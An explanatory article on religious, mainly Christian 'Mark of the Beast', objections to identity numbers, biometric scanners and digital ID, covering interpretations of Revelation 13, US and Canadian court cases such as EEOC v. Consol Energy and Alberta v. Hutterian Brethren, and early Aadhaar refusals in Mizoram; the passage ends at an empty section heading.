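# Religious objections to digital identity and proof-of-personhood systems

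## The biblical text, its readings and the systems it is applied to

Some people refuse, on religious grounds, the numbers, body scans and electronic credentials that states and companies use to recognise them. Digital ID systems let people prove who they are, or some fact about themselves, electronically. The best-known objections come from Christians who connect these systems with the Mark of the Beast, a sign in the Book of Revelation without which no one may buy or sell. In February 1996 the welfare department of Broome County, New York, told Liberty Buchanan and Kenneth Urbach, who had four children, that they had to undergo electronic finger imaging to keep their benefits. They refused because they believed that the scan might be the Mark and that taking it would damn them, and the whole family lost its cash aid and food stamps, according to the appeal judgment in *Buchanan v. Wing*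 (1997).

### The passage

John of Patmos wrote Revelation, the last book of the New Testament, towards the end of the first century for Christian congregations in Asia Minor, now western Turkey. Chapter 13 describes a beast from the sea and another from the land. The land beast makes people worship the sea beast, and in *Revelation 13:16–18* it forces everyone, "both small and great, both rich and poor, both free and slave", to take a mark on the right hand or the forehead. Nobody can buy or sell without the mark, which is the beast's name or the number of its name. John invites the reader to calculate the number and gives it as 666, though some manuscripts have 616.

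In Revelation 14, an angel warns that anyone who worships the beast and receives its mark will be tormented by fire, without rest day or night. Buchanan testified only that finger imaging "may be" the Mark, but for someone who believes in this punishment, even a small chance of incurring it outweighs a welfare payment.

Believers who apply the passage to a technology point to up to five shared features: a number, a place on the body, application to everybody, compulsion, and control over buying and selling. Few systems have all five, and people object to systems that have only some of them. Virginia Stevens, a New York mother who in 1976 refused Social Security numbers for her four children, expected an Antichrist, the great enemy of Christ in Christian teaching, to give every person a number. She told the federal court in *Stevens v. Berger* (1977) that the Social Security number fitted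 because people needed it to work, to cash cheques and so to buy things, although it put nothing on her children's hands or foreheads. The Broome County objection was about the body. Buchanan and Urbach already collected their benefits through a device like a cash machine, and they did not object to photographs or ink fingerprints.

### Four ways of reading it

Christians have long disagreed about what John's visions refer to. Ligonier's *Interpreting Revelation* (2012), an overview from a Calvinist teaching ministry, describes four main approaches and a fifth that combines them.

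Preterists (from a Latin root for "past") hold that John wrote mostly about events in or near his own time. In Bible Odyssey's *The Sign of the Beast*, for example, the sea beast is the Roman Empire, its heads are the emperors, and the land beast is probably the provincial council that promoted emperor worship in Asia Minor. The mark stands for allegiance, since it was hard to share in Roman prosperity without joining the cult. The number also fits this reading, because Hebrew letters double as numerals and "Neron Caesar" written in them adds up to 50 + 200 + 6 + 50 + 100 + 60 + 200 = 666. The Latin form of the name lacks the final n, which is worth 50, so it gives the 616 found in variant manuscripts.

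It is less clear whether traders ever wore an actual mark. In *The Mark of the Beast, Revelation 13:16*, Edwin Judge (1991) imagined people at Ephesus sacrificing to the emperor Domitian, whose temple stood beside the upper market, and then receiving an ink mark on the wrist or forehead before entering the market. Judge found scattered parallels, including tokens for the Roman grain dole and brands on runaway slaves, but no evidence that anyone applied such a test at the time. Willis Elliott, a minister who testified for the Stevens family, more confidently identified the mark with the *libellus*, a signed papyrus certifying that its holder had sacrificed to the emperor, and dated surviving examples to the first century. An extract on the same verses published by Zondervan Academic places the imperial demand for such certificates in the middle of the third century, which would be too late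 for John to have had them in mind.

Preterists believe the prophecy concerned Rome, so for them no modern ID card can fulfil it. They might still refuse a card that required worship or absolute loyalty, but they would be objecting to that requirement rather than to the card's number or chip.

Historicists read Revelation as a symbolic outline of church history from Christ's first coming to his return. Protestant reformers identified the harlot Babylon of chapter 17 with the Roman Catholic Church, and medieval interpreters identified the beast from the sea with the rise of Islam. For historicists, an ID card becomes important if the power they identify as the beast uses it to enforce false worship.

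Futurists place almost everything from chapter 4 onwards just before the second coming. The most influential version is dispensational premillennialism, a Protestant reading in which Revelation predicts literal future events, including a world ruler who controls trade. It developed in 19th-century prophecy conferences and reached ordinary readers through the notes of the Scofield Reference Bible of 1909, according to Christianity Today's *Died* (2024), an obituary of the prophecy writer Hal Lindsey. ID cards look most alarming under futurism, because a literal mark that governs all trade would need a system to administer it. But futurism also gives a reason to deny that any present card is the Mark. Dispensationalists generally expect the Rapture, in which Christ takes the church from the earth, to come before most of the events in these visions, and if the world ruler has not yet appeared,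 he cannot have imposed his mark.

Idealists read the visions as depicting a struggle between the church and its opponents that recurs throughout history, rather than as referring to any single event, person or institution. An idealist could see an example of the beast in an ID scheme that punished dissent, as in a Roman altar or a party membership card, without believing that John foresaw the scheme.

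Ligonier sees a problem with each reading that ties the visions to datable events. Futurism leaves little in them that concerned John's persecuted first readers, and consistent preterism leaves little that concerns readers today. Historicism assumes that the visions run in simple chronological order. The mixed approach avoids these problems but risks letting a vision mean almost anything.

None of the four schools, applied strictly, makes a present-day ID card the Mark. But objectors seldom apply a school's doctrine strictly, and a church's official interpretation is a poor guide to what its members will refuse. Buchanan studied the Bible at home, did not regularly attend a church and watched the religious television programme *The 700 Club*. The American Lutheran Church, to which the Stevens family belonged, apparently had no doctrine on Revelation 13 and encouraged members to interpret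 scripture for themselves.

### Not the Mark, but a step towards it

In September 2025, the British government announced a plan for a national digital ID. This prompted two Christian ministries to address the question directly, and both answered no, for different reasons.

*Are Digital IDs the Mark of the Beast?*, from the Seventh-day Adventist ministry Amazing Facts, argues that the Mark concerns worship and that its outward sign will be keeping Sunday sacred once the authorities compel it. Adventists are Protestants who keep Saturday as the Sabbath. *Answers to Questions on the Mark of the Beast*, from the church's own Biblical Research Institute, explains the reasoning. Revelation describes God's faithful people as those who keep the commandments, and the beast resembles a power in the Book of Daniel that tries to change "times and law". The Sabbath commandment is the only one of the ten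 that deals with time, so the final test must be over the day of worship. Adventists who reason this way identify the beast with the papacy, which they hold responsible for moving worship to Sunday. Adventists have no official position on 666, and the Institute cautions against interpreting scripture through the latest headlines.

It follows that nobody has the Mark now and a believer can carry a digital ID without receiving it. Amazing Facts still thinks governments will very likely use digital identification to enforce economic sanctions on people who keep the Saturday Sabbath.

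Hal Lindsey's ministry bases its answer on a futurist reading. Lindsey, who died in November 2024, did more than anyone to popularise dispensational premillennialism. *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), which he wrote with the journalist Carole C. Carlson, sold an estimated 35 million copies by the end of the century. In *The Broad Road Toward Antichrist*, on the ministry's website, Tom Gilbreath writes that Britain's digital ID is not the Mark "but it's a clear step in that direction". He argues that people who cannot work without the ID cannot earn the money to feed or house their families, so a card that officials call voluntary ends up governing purchases. He then expects the ID to spread to healthcare and bank accounts, and bank accounts to become unavoidable as cash disappears.

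A precursor reading holds that a technology prepares the system that will impose the Mark but is not the Mark itself. Bryan Smith sets this out most fully in Endtime Ministries' *Is a Central Bank Digital Currency the Mark of the Beast?* (2026), which concerns electronic money issued directly by a central bank. Smith starts from the premise that Revelation 13 foretells a government with authority over all commerce. John does not say how that authority would be enforced, and earlier generations could hardly imagine a way. Digital payments, biometric identification and artificial intelligence now make one conceivable. Smith concludes that technology has made the prophecy easier to fulfil but has not fulfilled it. Smith also treats receiving the Mark as an act of worship and submission, so using a digital currency today would not count as taking it.

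The reply "this is not the Mark" does not answer this argument, because the people who make the argument have already said the same. Broome County could show that its scanner used a video image, had no laser and left nothing on the finger. Those facts were relevant to Buchanan's fear but not to Gilbreath's concern about later uses. Gilbreath anticipates the assurance that Parliament would never permit abuse and answers that a later Parliament might, which no minister can rule out. The worry requires little certainty. *British digital ID*, from the British congregation Days Lane Baptist Church, expresses uncertainty about whether the card is the Mark's "prototype" and unease about who will inherit the power it creates.

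The precursor reading also has no date by which it must come true. Lindsey, by contrast, expected biblical prophecy to be fulfilled "within forty years or so of 1948", the year of Israel's founding. When 1988 passed uneventfully, many evangelicals dismissed him, although his books kept selling. A stalled precursor does not discredit those who hold the precursor reading in this way. Smith notes that Congress has moved to bar the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital dollar to the public until the end of 2030, but that private digital money continues to spread.

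The argument is compatible with every outcome, so it is very weak evidence that the end is near. But it also includes a secular prediction, that an identity system will acquire uses beyond its original purpose. Anyone can check that prediction, and it has proved correct for at least one large system in the United States.

### Earlier targets in the United States

The federal government created the Social Security number in 1936 only to track workers' earnings for pensions. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), a history in the Social Security Administration's bulletin, describes it as now a nearly universal identifier. Federal law made the number a condition of family welfare in the mid-1970s, and religious refusals reached the courts soon afterwards. David and Virginia Stevens gave the welfare office their own numbers, which they had obtained before they came to their convictions.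 They objected to numbers for their children, who would be unable to give them up as adults and might, the parents feared, lose their chance of Heaven. In California, Robert Dale Callahan went to court in 1979 over a number for his infant daughter Serena. He believed that Revelation condemns any universal number for human beings, the appeal court explained in *Callahan v. Woods* (1984).

Barcodes came next. A supermarket in Troy, Ohio, scanned the first product with a Universal Product Code on June 26, 1974, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The History of the Bar Code*. By 1982 the writer Mary Stewart Relfe was arguing in *The New Money System 666* that the barcode was the Mark. The supposed 666 comes from the guard bars, pairs of thin lines at the beginning, middle and end of the code that help the scanner find its place. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, they resemble the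 pattern for the digit six, so a reader who mistakes all three pairs for digits sees three sixes, but guard bars don't encode digits. The barcode is also on the goods and doesn't identify the shopper, so it is a weak match for the passage, except that it is present at nearly every sale.

Radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips fit the text much better. They often have no power source and send back an identifying code when a reader's radio signal activates them. An article in The Conversation, drawn from the book *A Billion Little Pieces*, traces the religious alarm to two practices among people who chose to get implants: they usually had the chip put in the hand, and some loaded it with credit card details. *Spychips*, a bestselling book on RFID and surveillance, also came out in a version for evangelical Christians with added passages on Revelation. When a Wisconsin company offered its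 employees free implants in 2017, its Google listing received more than 100 one-star reviews, many of them calling it a sin to use the chips for identification or payment. A chip in the hand that carried a code and could be used for payment was enough to draw these objections, even though the implants were voluntary.

### Objections from other sources

Islamic eschatology, or teaching about the end of the world and final judgment, has its own deceiver, the Dajjal. The Qur'an does not name him, but hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, describe him as blind in one eye, with "unbeliever" written between his eyes. In one report in the collection *Sahih Muslim*, people who accept the Dajjal receive rain and well-fed herds, while those who reject him suffer drought and lose their property. Revelation also describes writing on the forehead and material hardship for those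 who refuse, but in the hadith the writing is on the deceiver rather than his followers and contains no number. The Dajjal's single eye can also be compared to a camera or eye scanner, a comparison Revelation does not offer.

Other objections draw on biblical passages about counting people, not on end-times prophecy. In the Second Book of Samuel, King David orders a count of his people, and a plague kills 70,000 of them. Exodus requires each man in a census to pay half a shekel so that no plague will follow. Some religious Jews still avoid counting people directly. When the House of Commons debated a national census in 1753, one member reported that constituents feared an epidemic would follow.

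Photo cards, which Buchanan would have accepted, raise a separate objection based on the commandment against making images. In the early 1980s Frances Quaring, a Christian in Nebraska, refused on that ground to have her picture on a driving licence. So did the Hutterites of Wilson Colony in Alberta, members of a communal Anabaptist church, whose case reached the Supreme Court of Canada in 2009.

Stephen Roy and Karen Miller, parents in Pennsylvania, refused a Social Security number for their daughter, Little Bird of the Snow, because it would violate their Native American beliefs, according to a summary by the Federalist Society, an American legal organisation. Roy believed that a unique number would rob the child of her spirit. The Amish object to Social Security insurance itself, and Congress created an exemption from the tax for members of sects whose tenets oppose receiving the benefits.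 A writer in The Catholic Herald (2025) responded to Britain's digital ID plan by citing as a precedent the Christian dissenters who defied the established church in the 16th and 17th centuries.

### What an identity system does

A system's function partly determines which of these objections it provokes. Identification establishes who a person is, usually by linking them to a record such as a name or number. Authentication checks that someone presenting a credential is its rightful holder. A uniqueness check determines whether a person has already enrolled, perhaps under another name. The state used finger imaging in Broome County as a uniqueness check, to catch people drawing benefits twice.

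A biometric is a bodily measurement, such as a fingerprint, face or iris pattern, used to recognise a person. Software turns a scan into a numerical template and scores its similarity to a stored one. Authentication needs only one comparison, but a uniqueness check compares the new template with every record in the database, so a false match becomes more likely as the database grows. If two different people's templates match by mistake with probability *f*, and the comparisons are independent, the probability that a newcomer to a database of *N* people falsely matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With *f* at one in a million and *N* at one million, that is about 63 per cent. Large schemes therefore look for more distinctive measurements, such as several fingers or both irises. They also need everyone in the database, because a person whose template is missing can enrol elsewhere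 without detection. A biometric uniqueness check therefore requires, for engineering reasons, two of the features that believers find in Revelation 13: reliance on the body and universal reach.

People get the meaning of a scan from an interpretive frame rather than from its engineering. A frame is a shared story about what an event is, who is to blame and what to do about it. In Buchanan's frame, the scan might be a branding by the Antichrist, and the remedy was to refuse it. A civil-liberties frame can lead to the same refusal out of concern about surveillance and the state. The judge in *Stevens v. Berger* had to tell the two apart, because civil-liberties groups were attacking the spread of Social Security numbers in the same years, and Virginia Stevens's complaint that the number gave power "to control human life" could have come from one of them. The judge classed her belief as religious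 after hearing her and her pastor describe the Bible study behind it. Most people who decline an identity scheme never give such testimony, and an observer who knows only that they declined cannot tell which frame led them to refuse.

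## A miner's hand scanner and how courts treat religious refusal

Beverly Butcher, a West Virginia coal miner who left his job over a hand scanner, explained his refusal in court under oath. He joined Consol Energy in April 1975 and moved to its Robinson Run mine in September 1977, according to *Mining company doomed in resurrected 'mark of the beast' lawsuit*, the law firm Burr & Forman's account of the appeal. The two dates probably explain why some accounts give him 35 years of service and others 37. Judge Pamela Harris, who wrote the Fourth Circuit appeals court's opinion in *EEOC v. Consol Energy* (2017), put it at 37. Butcher was an ordained minister and the associate pastor of his evangelical church, and he had a clean disciplinary record.

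### From the scanner to the verdict

Shift foremen at Robinson Run used to record the miners' hours. In the summer of 2012 Consol installed a scanner that measured the shape of each miner's right hand and linked it to a personnel number. Butcher told his union representative that he had a religious objection, and the company asked for a letter from his pastor. The pastor vouched for Butcher's dedication to Christ. Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Defends "Mark of The Beast" Ruling* reports that Butcher later admitted the pastor did not share his view of the scanner.

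In a letter of his own, Butcher accepted that the scanner gave him no number or mark, but called it "a device leading up to that time when it will come to fruition". He drew a stricter conclusion from this precursor reading than Endtime Ministries does. Bryan Smith thinks a Christian can use today's technology without taking the Mark, but Butcher believed that joining the identification system would itself pledge his allegiance to the Antichrist.

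Butcher met the mine's superintendent and a human resources supervisor, and offered to check in with his shift supervisor or punch a time clock instead. The human resources supervisor gave him a letter from the scanner's manufacturer, Recognition Systems. In it, the company gave an assurance that the device could neither detect nor place a mark on anybody. It also interpreted Revelation as placing the Mark on the right hand or the forehead, and concluded that a Christian could safely scan the left hand. The product "does not, in fact, assign the Mark of the Beast", the manufacturer wrote, as quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Mark of the Beast Workplace Concerns Lead to Half Million Dollar Verdict*. The managers asked Butcher to review the letter with his pastor and, if he still objected, to bring a statement of his church's opposition.

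The manufacturer had read the verse closely but misunderstood Butcher's objection. Butcher had already told the managers that he would not scan either hand, because he objected to the system itself, whichever part of his body it scanned.

Two miners could not enrol in the hand scanner because of injuries, so Consol let them type their personnel numbers on a keypad attached to the machine. On July 25, 2012, a senior human resources official approved the keypad for them and wrote in the same email, "let's make our religious objector use his left hand". A company witness later testified that the keypad cost nothing extra for the two miners and would have cost nothing extra for Butcher, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2018).

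Managers told Butcher on August 6 that he would have to scan his left hand. He spent four days praying and rereading scripture, then refused. The managers handed him a disciplinary policy under which the first two missed scans would bring written warnings, the third a suspension and the fourth a suspension with intent to dismiss. Butcher asked them to find a way for him to stay. They would not, so he retired under protest, about five years earlier than he had planned. His union told him about the keypad a few days later. After months of looking for work, he became a carpenter's helper through a temporary agency.

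The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued on his behalf. In January 2015 a jury found for Butcher and awarded him $150,000. Judge Frederick Stamp added $436,860.74 for lost pay and benefits, for a total of about $586,860, and barred the companies for three years from refusing reasonable religious accommodations to the scanner, according to the EEOC's *Court Awards Over Half Million Dollars Against Consol Energy/Consolidation Coal* (2015). The Fourth Circuit upheld the result in June 2017, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Consol's appeal in February 2018.

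Butcher received no punitive damages. In its *Reply Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Cross-Appellant*, the EEOC argued that the jury should at least have considered them, because Consol's managers had testified that they knew the law required employers to accommodate religion. Stamp had found too little evidence of malice or reckless indifference to put the question to the jury, and the appeal judges agreed with him.

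### What an employee has to prove

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires employers to accommodate their workers' religious practices unless doing so would cause "undue hardship". An accommodation is a change to a rule that lets a religious objector comply in another way, such as by using a keypad instead of a scanner. Stamp set out the test in *U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Consol Energy, Inc. et al* (2016), his ruling on Consol's motions after the trial. The employee must first prove that they have a sincere religious belief that conflicts with a job requirement, that they told the employer about it, and that they suffered for refusing to comply. The employer must then show either that it offered a reasonable accommodation or that any accommodation would have caused undue hardship.

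Consol did not dispute Butcher's sincerity but denied that using the scanner conflicted with his beliefs. Its lawyers argued that he was worried about "the unknown future of technology" and had conceded that the present scanner left no mark, so he could use it without breaking any belief he actually held. The EEOC replied that a believer may refuse even the first step of a process he considers immoral. Stamp found ample evidence of a conflict, because Butcher had testified that taking part would itself be a pledge to the Antichrist.

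A precursor reading can therefore support a claim, but only if the employee believes that using the precursor is already wrong. An employee who shared Smith's view that the system is ominous but using it is no sin would probably lose at this point.

Consol also argued that it had not dismissed Butcher. US law treats a resignation as a dismissal when working conditions become so intolerable that a reasonable person would feel compelled to leave. The company pointed out that Butcher could have stayed and fought any discipline through the union's grievance procedure. The courts answered that he did not have to do so, because the company had already refused him an accommodation it knew was available. The procedure would not have helped much anyway, because the union filed a grievance after he left but withdrew it after concluding that its contract with Consol did not cover religious discrimination.

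Courts applying the test do not consider whether the employee's belief is true. The appeal judges wrote that neither an employer nor a court may "question the correctness or even the plausibility of Butcher's religious understandings". A jury that decided whether the Mark can go on a left hand would be using state authority to settle Christian doctrine, which the First Amendment forbids. The pastor's disagreement was legally irrelevant for the same reason. So was the family's distrust of supermarket scanners, which Consol's lawyers asked about at trial to try to make Butcher's family look irrational.

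An employer can still guard against invented beliefs by challenging the employee's sincerity, which is a question of fact. A jury can consider whether the employee acted on the belief before it became convenient and what he gave up for it. Consol would have had trouble challenging the miner's sincerity because he left a job he wanted to keep.

### How much an accommodation may cost

Butcher won under a standard that usually favoured employers. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trans World Airlines v. Hardison* (1977) had led lower courts to treat any cost above a "de minimis", or trivial, amount as undue hardship. Lawyers at Sherman & Howard noted that Consol would have owed Butcher nothing if the keypad had cost more than a trivial amount. Consol lost because its own witness put the cost at zero. The verdict was large, but it gave little help to objectors whose employers had no free alternative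 in place.

In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court made it harder for employers to refuse religious accommodations. Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian, had asked the Postal Service to excuse him from Sunday work. All nine justices agreed that an employer refusing an accommodation must show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business". A trivial burden is no longer enough, as Howe (2023) explained in *Justices rule in favor of evangelical Christian postal worker*. Employers also cannot rely on resentment from colleagues who dislike the employee's religion or the idea of accommodating it.

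Suppose Consol had no keypad and needed to pay a foreman for ten minutes a day to write down Butcher's hours. Under the old test, the company could plausibly have refused. After *Groff*, it would have to show that the cost was substantial for a mining company, which would be difficult. A small firm, or one that uses the scan to control access to something dangerous, would have a better argument. *Groff* changed only the last step of the test, so the employee still has to prove a sincere belief and a real conflict.

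### When the government runs the system

Title VII applies only to employment. Someone who refuses a scan at a welfare office or a badge at school has to rely on the Constitution's protection of religious exercise or on a state statute, and these have been harder to use.

In *Bowen v. Roy* (1986), the Supreme Court heard the case of Pennsylvania parents who refused a Social Security number for their daughter, Little Bird of the Snow. Stephen Roy had given the welfare office his own number and those of his wife and elder daughter. Counsel told the Court that Roy feared the number's function as a unique identifier and that adding the girl's full tribal name to it would not have satisfied him. On the last day of the trial, a federal official discovered that she already had a number. The government suggested that the case was now pointless because, by Roy's own account, her spirit must already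 be gone. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Roy returned to the stand and testified that only use of the number would rob her of her spirit.

Eight of the nine justices ruled that the government could go on using the number. The Constitution protects people from certain kinds of compulsion but gives them no right to dictate the government's internal procedures, according to the O'Connor Institute's *Bowen v. Roy*. No majority agreed on whether the state could make the parents supply a number. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought it could not, because the government had not shown that excusing a few sincere objectors would hamper its efforts against fraud. Under *Roy*, an objection to officials numbering a file is unlikely to succeed, because they can do it without the person's help. A fingerprint or iris scan requires the person to take part, so it is closer to the question the justices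 left open.

Four years later, in *Employment Division v. Smith*, the court made such claims harder to win. If a rule is neutral towards religion and applies to everybody, the government needs only a rational reason for it, even when the rule burdens someone's faith.

Liberty Buchanan and Kenneth Urbach, the Broome County couple who refused finger imaging, lost on narrower grounds. New York's welfare rules excused people who had "good cause" for not complying. The judges upheld the loss of benefits because the couple had no competent proof that the system involved an invasive procedure that would mark them. Buchanan had spoken of lasers and an inserted chip, but admitted that she had "no idea" whether the machine used a laser. According to the judgment on FindLaw, the couple had earlier offered prints made with ink or clay, which the department had no workable way to transfer into its system.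 Buchanan then offered to have only her left index finger imaged, but withdrew the offer after the department accepted it.

The ruling can be reconciled with Butcher's victory because Buchanan's objection rested partly on a factual claim about what the machine did, and a court can check facts without judging theology. Butcher had conceded the facts, so Consol could not defeat his objection by describing how the scanner worked.

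The next Broome County case fits this explanation badly. Katerina Medvedev's family, with seven children, also refused finger imaging in 1996. They believed that the beast would use the computer to put his seal on people, and that taking part would betray Christ. Much like Butcher, they objected to what the computer was for, and they had not objected to lasers. According to the judgment in FindLaw's *Medvedev v. Wing*, the same court still called the case "strikingly similar" to Buchanan's, observed again that the procedure used no lasers, and upheld the loss of benefits.

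Governor Andrew Cuomo ended New York's finger imaging requirement for food stamps in 2012 to remove barriers to claiming, since 30 per cent of eligible New Yorkers, more than 1.4 million people, were not receiving them, according to Montgomery (2012), in *Governor Cuomo Announces New York State to End Finger Imaging Requirement*. The decision was unrelated to religious objections based on Revelation.

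### A badge without its chip

Andrea Hernandez was 15 when her school in San Antonio, Texas, began testing identity badges with RFID chips. Sensors used the chips to show roughly where each pupil was on campus, which helped the district count attendance and claim state funding. Pupils could also use the badges to buy lunch and borrow library books. Her father, Steve Hernandez, believed the chip was the Mark and wrote that letting the school track his daughter would condemn the family to hell.

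The Northside school district offered her a badge with the chip and battery removed. The family refused that as well. Steve Hernandez, quoting Revelation 13, wrote that wearing it would make her appear to support the programme and to have taken the mark so that she could "participate in the economy of the school". The district told her to accept the chipless badge or return to her home high school, where she could wear her old badge.

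In January 2013 Judge Orlando Garcia refused to block the transfer. The badge rule applied to every pupil on the campus, so under *Smith* it needed only a rational purpose, and identifying pupils for safety and attendance was easily enough. In *A.H. ex rel. Hernandez v. Northside Independent School District*, Garcia accepted that the family sincerely believed the chip was the Mark. He did not accept the father's claims that it was radioactive and tracked pupils' every move, because those were claims about technology. He reasoned that once the district had offered to remove the chip, any remaining refusal was "a secular choice". Texas's own religious freedom statute bars a lawsuit when the public body has already offered a suitable remedy.

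The Rutherford Institute, a civil-liberties group that backed the family, complained that Garcia had made the court "an arbiter of what is and is not religious", according to Techdirt's *School District Wins Suit Filed Against It By Student* (2013). The complaint has some force, because Steve Hernandez had cited scripture against the chipless badge before the lawsuit began, and refusing even to appear to honour a false power is a familiar religious scruple. But he had testified that removing the chip would meet his concern "to a certain extent", and that accepting the badge would make him "look like a fool". The family had asked from the start for the whole programme to end, while Butcher asked only for another way to record his own hours.

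The Hernandez family lost the case, but the district dropped the badges in July 2013, as the family had wanted. Its spokesman listed the court case and bad publicity among the reasons, along with the extra staff time and feedback from parents, pupils and staff. Palacios (2013) reported in *Embattled RFID Pilot Program Discontinued At Northside ISD* that the project cost $270,000, while attendance rose by about half a percentage point and brought in $136,000. Both schools were running other attendance schemes at the time, so some of that money may not have come from the badges. This evidence doesn't show how much the religious objection contributed to the district's decision.

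### Can a database afford exceptions?

Orthodox Christians have challenged identity numbers in courts in Europe and Ukraine, and a petition in India has raised religious objections to Aadhaar, the country's biometric identity number. In Canada, *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009) depended on whether excusing a few people damages an identity system for everyone else, a practical question that the American cases had barely addressed.

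The Hutterites of Wilson Colony object to being photographed at all. Alberta had issued photoless licences to some drivers since 1974, but in 2003 it ended the exception and put every licence holder's picture into a facial recognition database. At that time 453 people held photoless licences, 56 per cent of them Hutterites. The province offered to leave the picture off the card if it could keep one in the database. Members would still have had to be photographed, so the offer did not meet their objection, just as the left-hand scan had not met Butcher's. The colony proposed a photoless licence stamped as not valid for identification.

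The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them by four votes to three. Alberta had conceded that the rule limited their religious freedom, so the judges had to decide whether it could justify the limit. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for the majority, based her reasoning on how the database worked. The software checked whether each applicant was already in the database, which it could not do if the person's earlier picture was missing. An impostor could also apply in the name of someone who had never been photographed, and the software would have no picture to compare with his. McLachlin concluded that any exemption would weaken the system and that Alberta had no less restrictive way to reach its goal. She considered the burden on the colony tolerable, since nobody has to drive and the members could hire outside drivers.

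A missing photograph matters less when officials use photographs only to check that a card belongs to the person holding it. Frances Quaring, the Nebraska woman who refused a licence photograph, won her case in 1984, when an appeals court noted that the state already issued several kinds of permit without pictures. The US Supreme Court split four to four the following year, which left the ruling in place. Without her picture, a police officer would have had more trouble confirming who she was, but could have checked every other driver as before. In Alberta's system, a missing photograph also reduces what the software can detect about other applicants.

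Justice Rosalie Abella argued in dissent that Alberta's database was far from universal. More than 700,000 Albertans had no driving licence and so were not pictured in it, and exempting a few hundred Hutterites would hardly change that. She added that the province had exempted them for 29 years without evidence of any harm. Abella thought the majority had badly underestimated the burden on the colony, whose religious life depends on supporting itself and which would now have to rely on outsiders for transport. Justice Louis LeBel, also dissenting, objected that the majority had dismissed alternatives merely because they would serve the province's aim a little less completely.

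McLachlin's answer to the point about the 700,000 Albertans without licences was that the province was trying to protect its licensing system, not to stop all identity theft, and that people without licences leave no gap in that system. That is a fair reply, but it does not show that a few hundred exemptions would have done much damage. The province knew who the exempt drivers were and could have flagged their records, so that staff would check by hand any application made in their names. Such checks become harder to sustain as exemptions multiply, and they depend on officials being able to tell who qualifies. Officials can easily confirm that someone belongs to a Hutterite colony, but it would be much harder to verify a private conviction like Butcher's, which his own pastor did not share.

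## Aadhaar in Mizoram and Meghalaya

Aadhaar is India's 12-digit identity number, linked to fingerprints and to face and iris scans. The government launched it in 2009 and keeps everybody's details in a central database, according to Global Voices' *Despite proven flaws, India's biometric ID scheme was upheld* (2018). The best-documented religious refusals come from Mizoram and Meghalaya, two small north-eastern states where most people are Christian.

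### How Aadhaar works and what people need it for

To enrol in Aadhaar, a person gives ten fingerprints, iris scans, a facial photograph and personal details, according to *Questions of Fact* (2018), from the French research institute Ifri. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs the scheme, relies on these measurements to stop anyone getting a second number (Khera, *Aadhaar Failures*, 2019). There were about 1.35 billion live numbers in February 2026 (UIDAI, 2026). By the false-match formula given earlier, keeping a newcomer's risk of a false match to 1 per cent in a database of that size would require an error rate of about one in 135 billion per comparison, which a single finger could not achieve. The iris-scanning project Worldcoin later cited Aadhaar as a forerunner.

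Authentication is simpler. When somebody claims a subsidy, the office paying it sends a request to UIDAI, which checks the claimant's identity and replies, according to the official report of the Supreme Court of India (2018). A mobile app launched in early 2026 lets holders show and verify their identity while revealing less data (New India Samachar, *New Aadhaar App Launched, Adding 5 Profiles*, 2026), but they still have to enrol first.

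By 2017 people needed an Aadhaar number for subsidised grain, school meals and tax returns, Scroll.in reported, although the Supreme Court had ordered several times since 2013 that nobody should need one for welfare. The tax requirement came from a clause that Parliament added to the Income Tax Act that year, which the court examined in *Binoy Viswam versus Union of India* (2017). Banks and other companies were also pressing customers to link their accounts. UIDAI promoted Aadhaar as "an instrument whereby a person can enter into any transaction" without another document, a description the court later quoted, according to JURIST's *India Supreme Court partially upholds world's largest biometric data system* (2018). UIDAI meant this as a convenience, but a reader of Revelation 13:17 could find it close to a description of the Mark, without which nobody can buy or sell.

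### The first refusals in Mizoram

In Mizoram, the refusals began before UIDAI had issued any Aadhaar numbers, then known as unique identification (UID) numbers. On May 15, 2010, officials there started the first phase of the 2011 census and also collected names for the National Population Register, which the government planned to use in issuing UID numbers. Mazumdar (2010), in Open's *Is the Unique Identity Project Satan's Mark?*, found that some highly educated people in Aizawl, the state capital, were among those refusing to give any information.

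The refusers' economic argument was at first about property. According to Governance Now's *Mizoram wants census deadline extension* (2010), the Press Trust of India news agency reported that UIDAI had barred anyone without the new card from buying or selling property. The refusers reasoned that a card authorising such sales would make its holder a follower of the Beast.

Several of them explained their objections in Open's *In Mizoram, the Omen*. Hmingropuia, a former primary school teacher who drove an auto-rickshaw, objected only to the number. His driving licence also had one, but he thought the UID card was different because it would serve many purposes, including property sales. He also connected it to a United Nations programme of censuses and cited a prophecy, which does not appear in Revelation, that the "prince of darkness" would count everybody. This prophecy made the census itself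 look like part of the danger. Kapzuala, an evangelist with the Church of God, accepted the census and refused only the number and the biometrics.

Kaptawni, a widow who sold second-hand clothes, expected the government to say that Aadhaar cards could be lost or forged and then to replace them with chips in people's foreheads or arms. T Pachhinga, a 73-year-old former railway constable, thought he might lose his pension, his medical treatment and the use of a bank. To protect his family, he had transferred everything he owned to his wife, who did not share his belief. The government did later try to make Aadhaar compulsory for bank accounts, until the Supreme Court struck the requirement down.

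The larger churches opposed the refusers. The Synod of the Presbyterian Church, the largest in Mizoram, told members that every citizen had a duty to cooperate with the census and condemned people who were frightening them with the number of the beast, according to The Assam Tribune's *Census hits roadblock in Mizoram*. At a seminar in Aizawl, the Christian scholar PC Biaksiama argued that Revelation puts the Mark on the hand or forehead, not on a card or document, and part of the audience walked out. His reading of the verse was sound, but it was a weak defence of a scheme that scanned people's fingers and eyes, and it did not address the concern of Kaptawni, who already expected a chip to replace the card.

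In February 2011 Lal Thanhawla, the chief minister, took a harder line, calling the refusers "non-citizens" who might lose government benefits, according to Zee News' *Staying away from Census makes one non-citizen* (2011). He said some had also taken their children out of school, and a regional church official described the refusers as people who had rejected "all the worldly things". Refusing the number was part of these families' wider withdrawal from the state, so a redesigned card would probably not have changed their minds.

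### Mizos Against Biometric Enrolment

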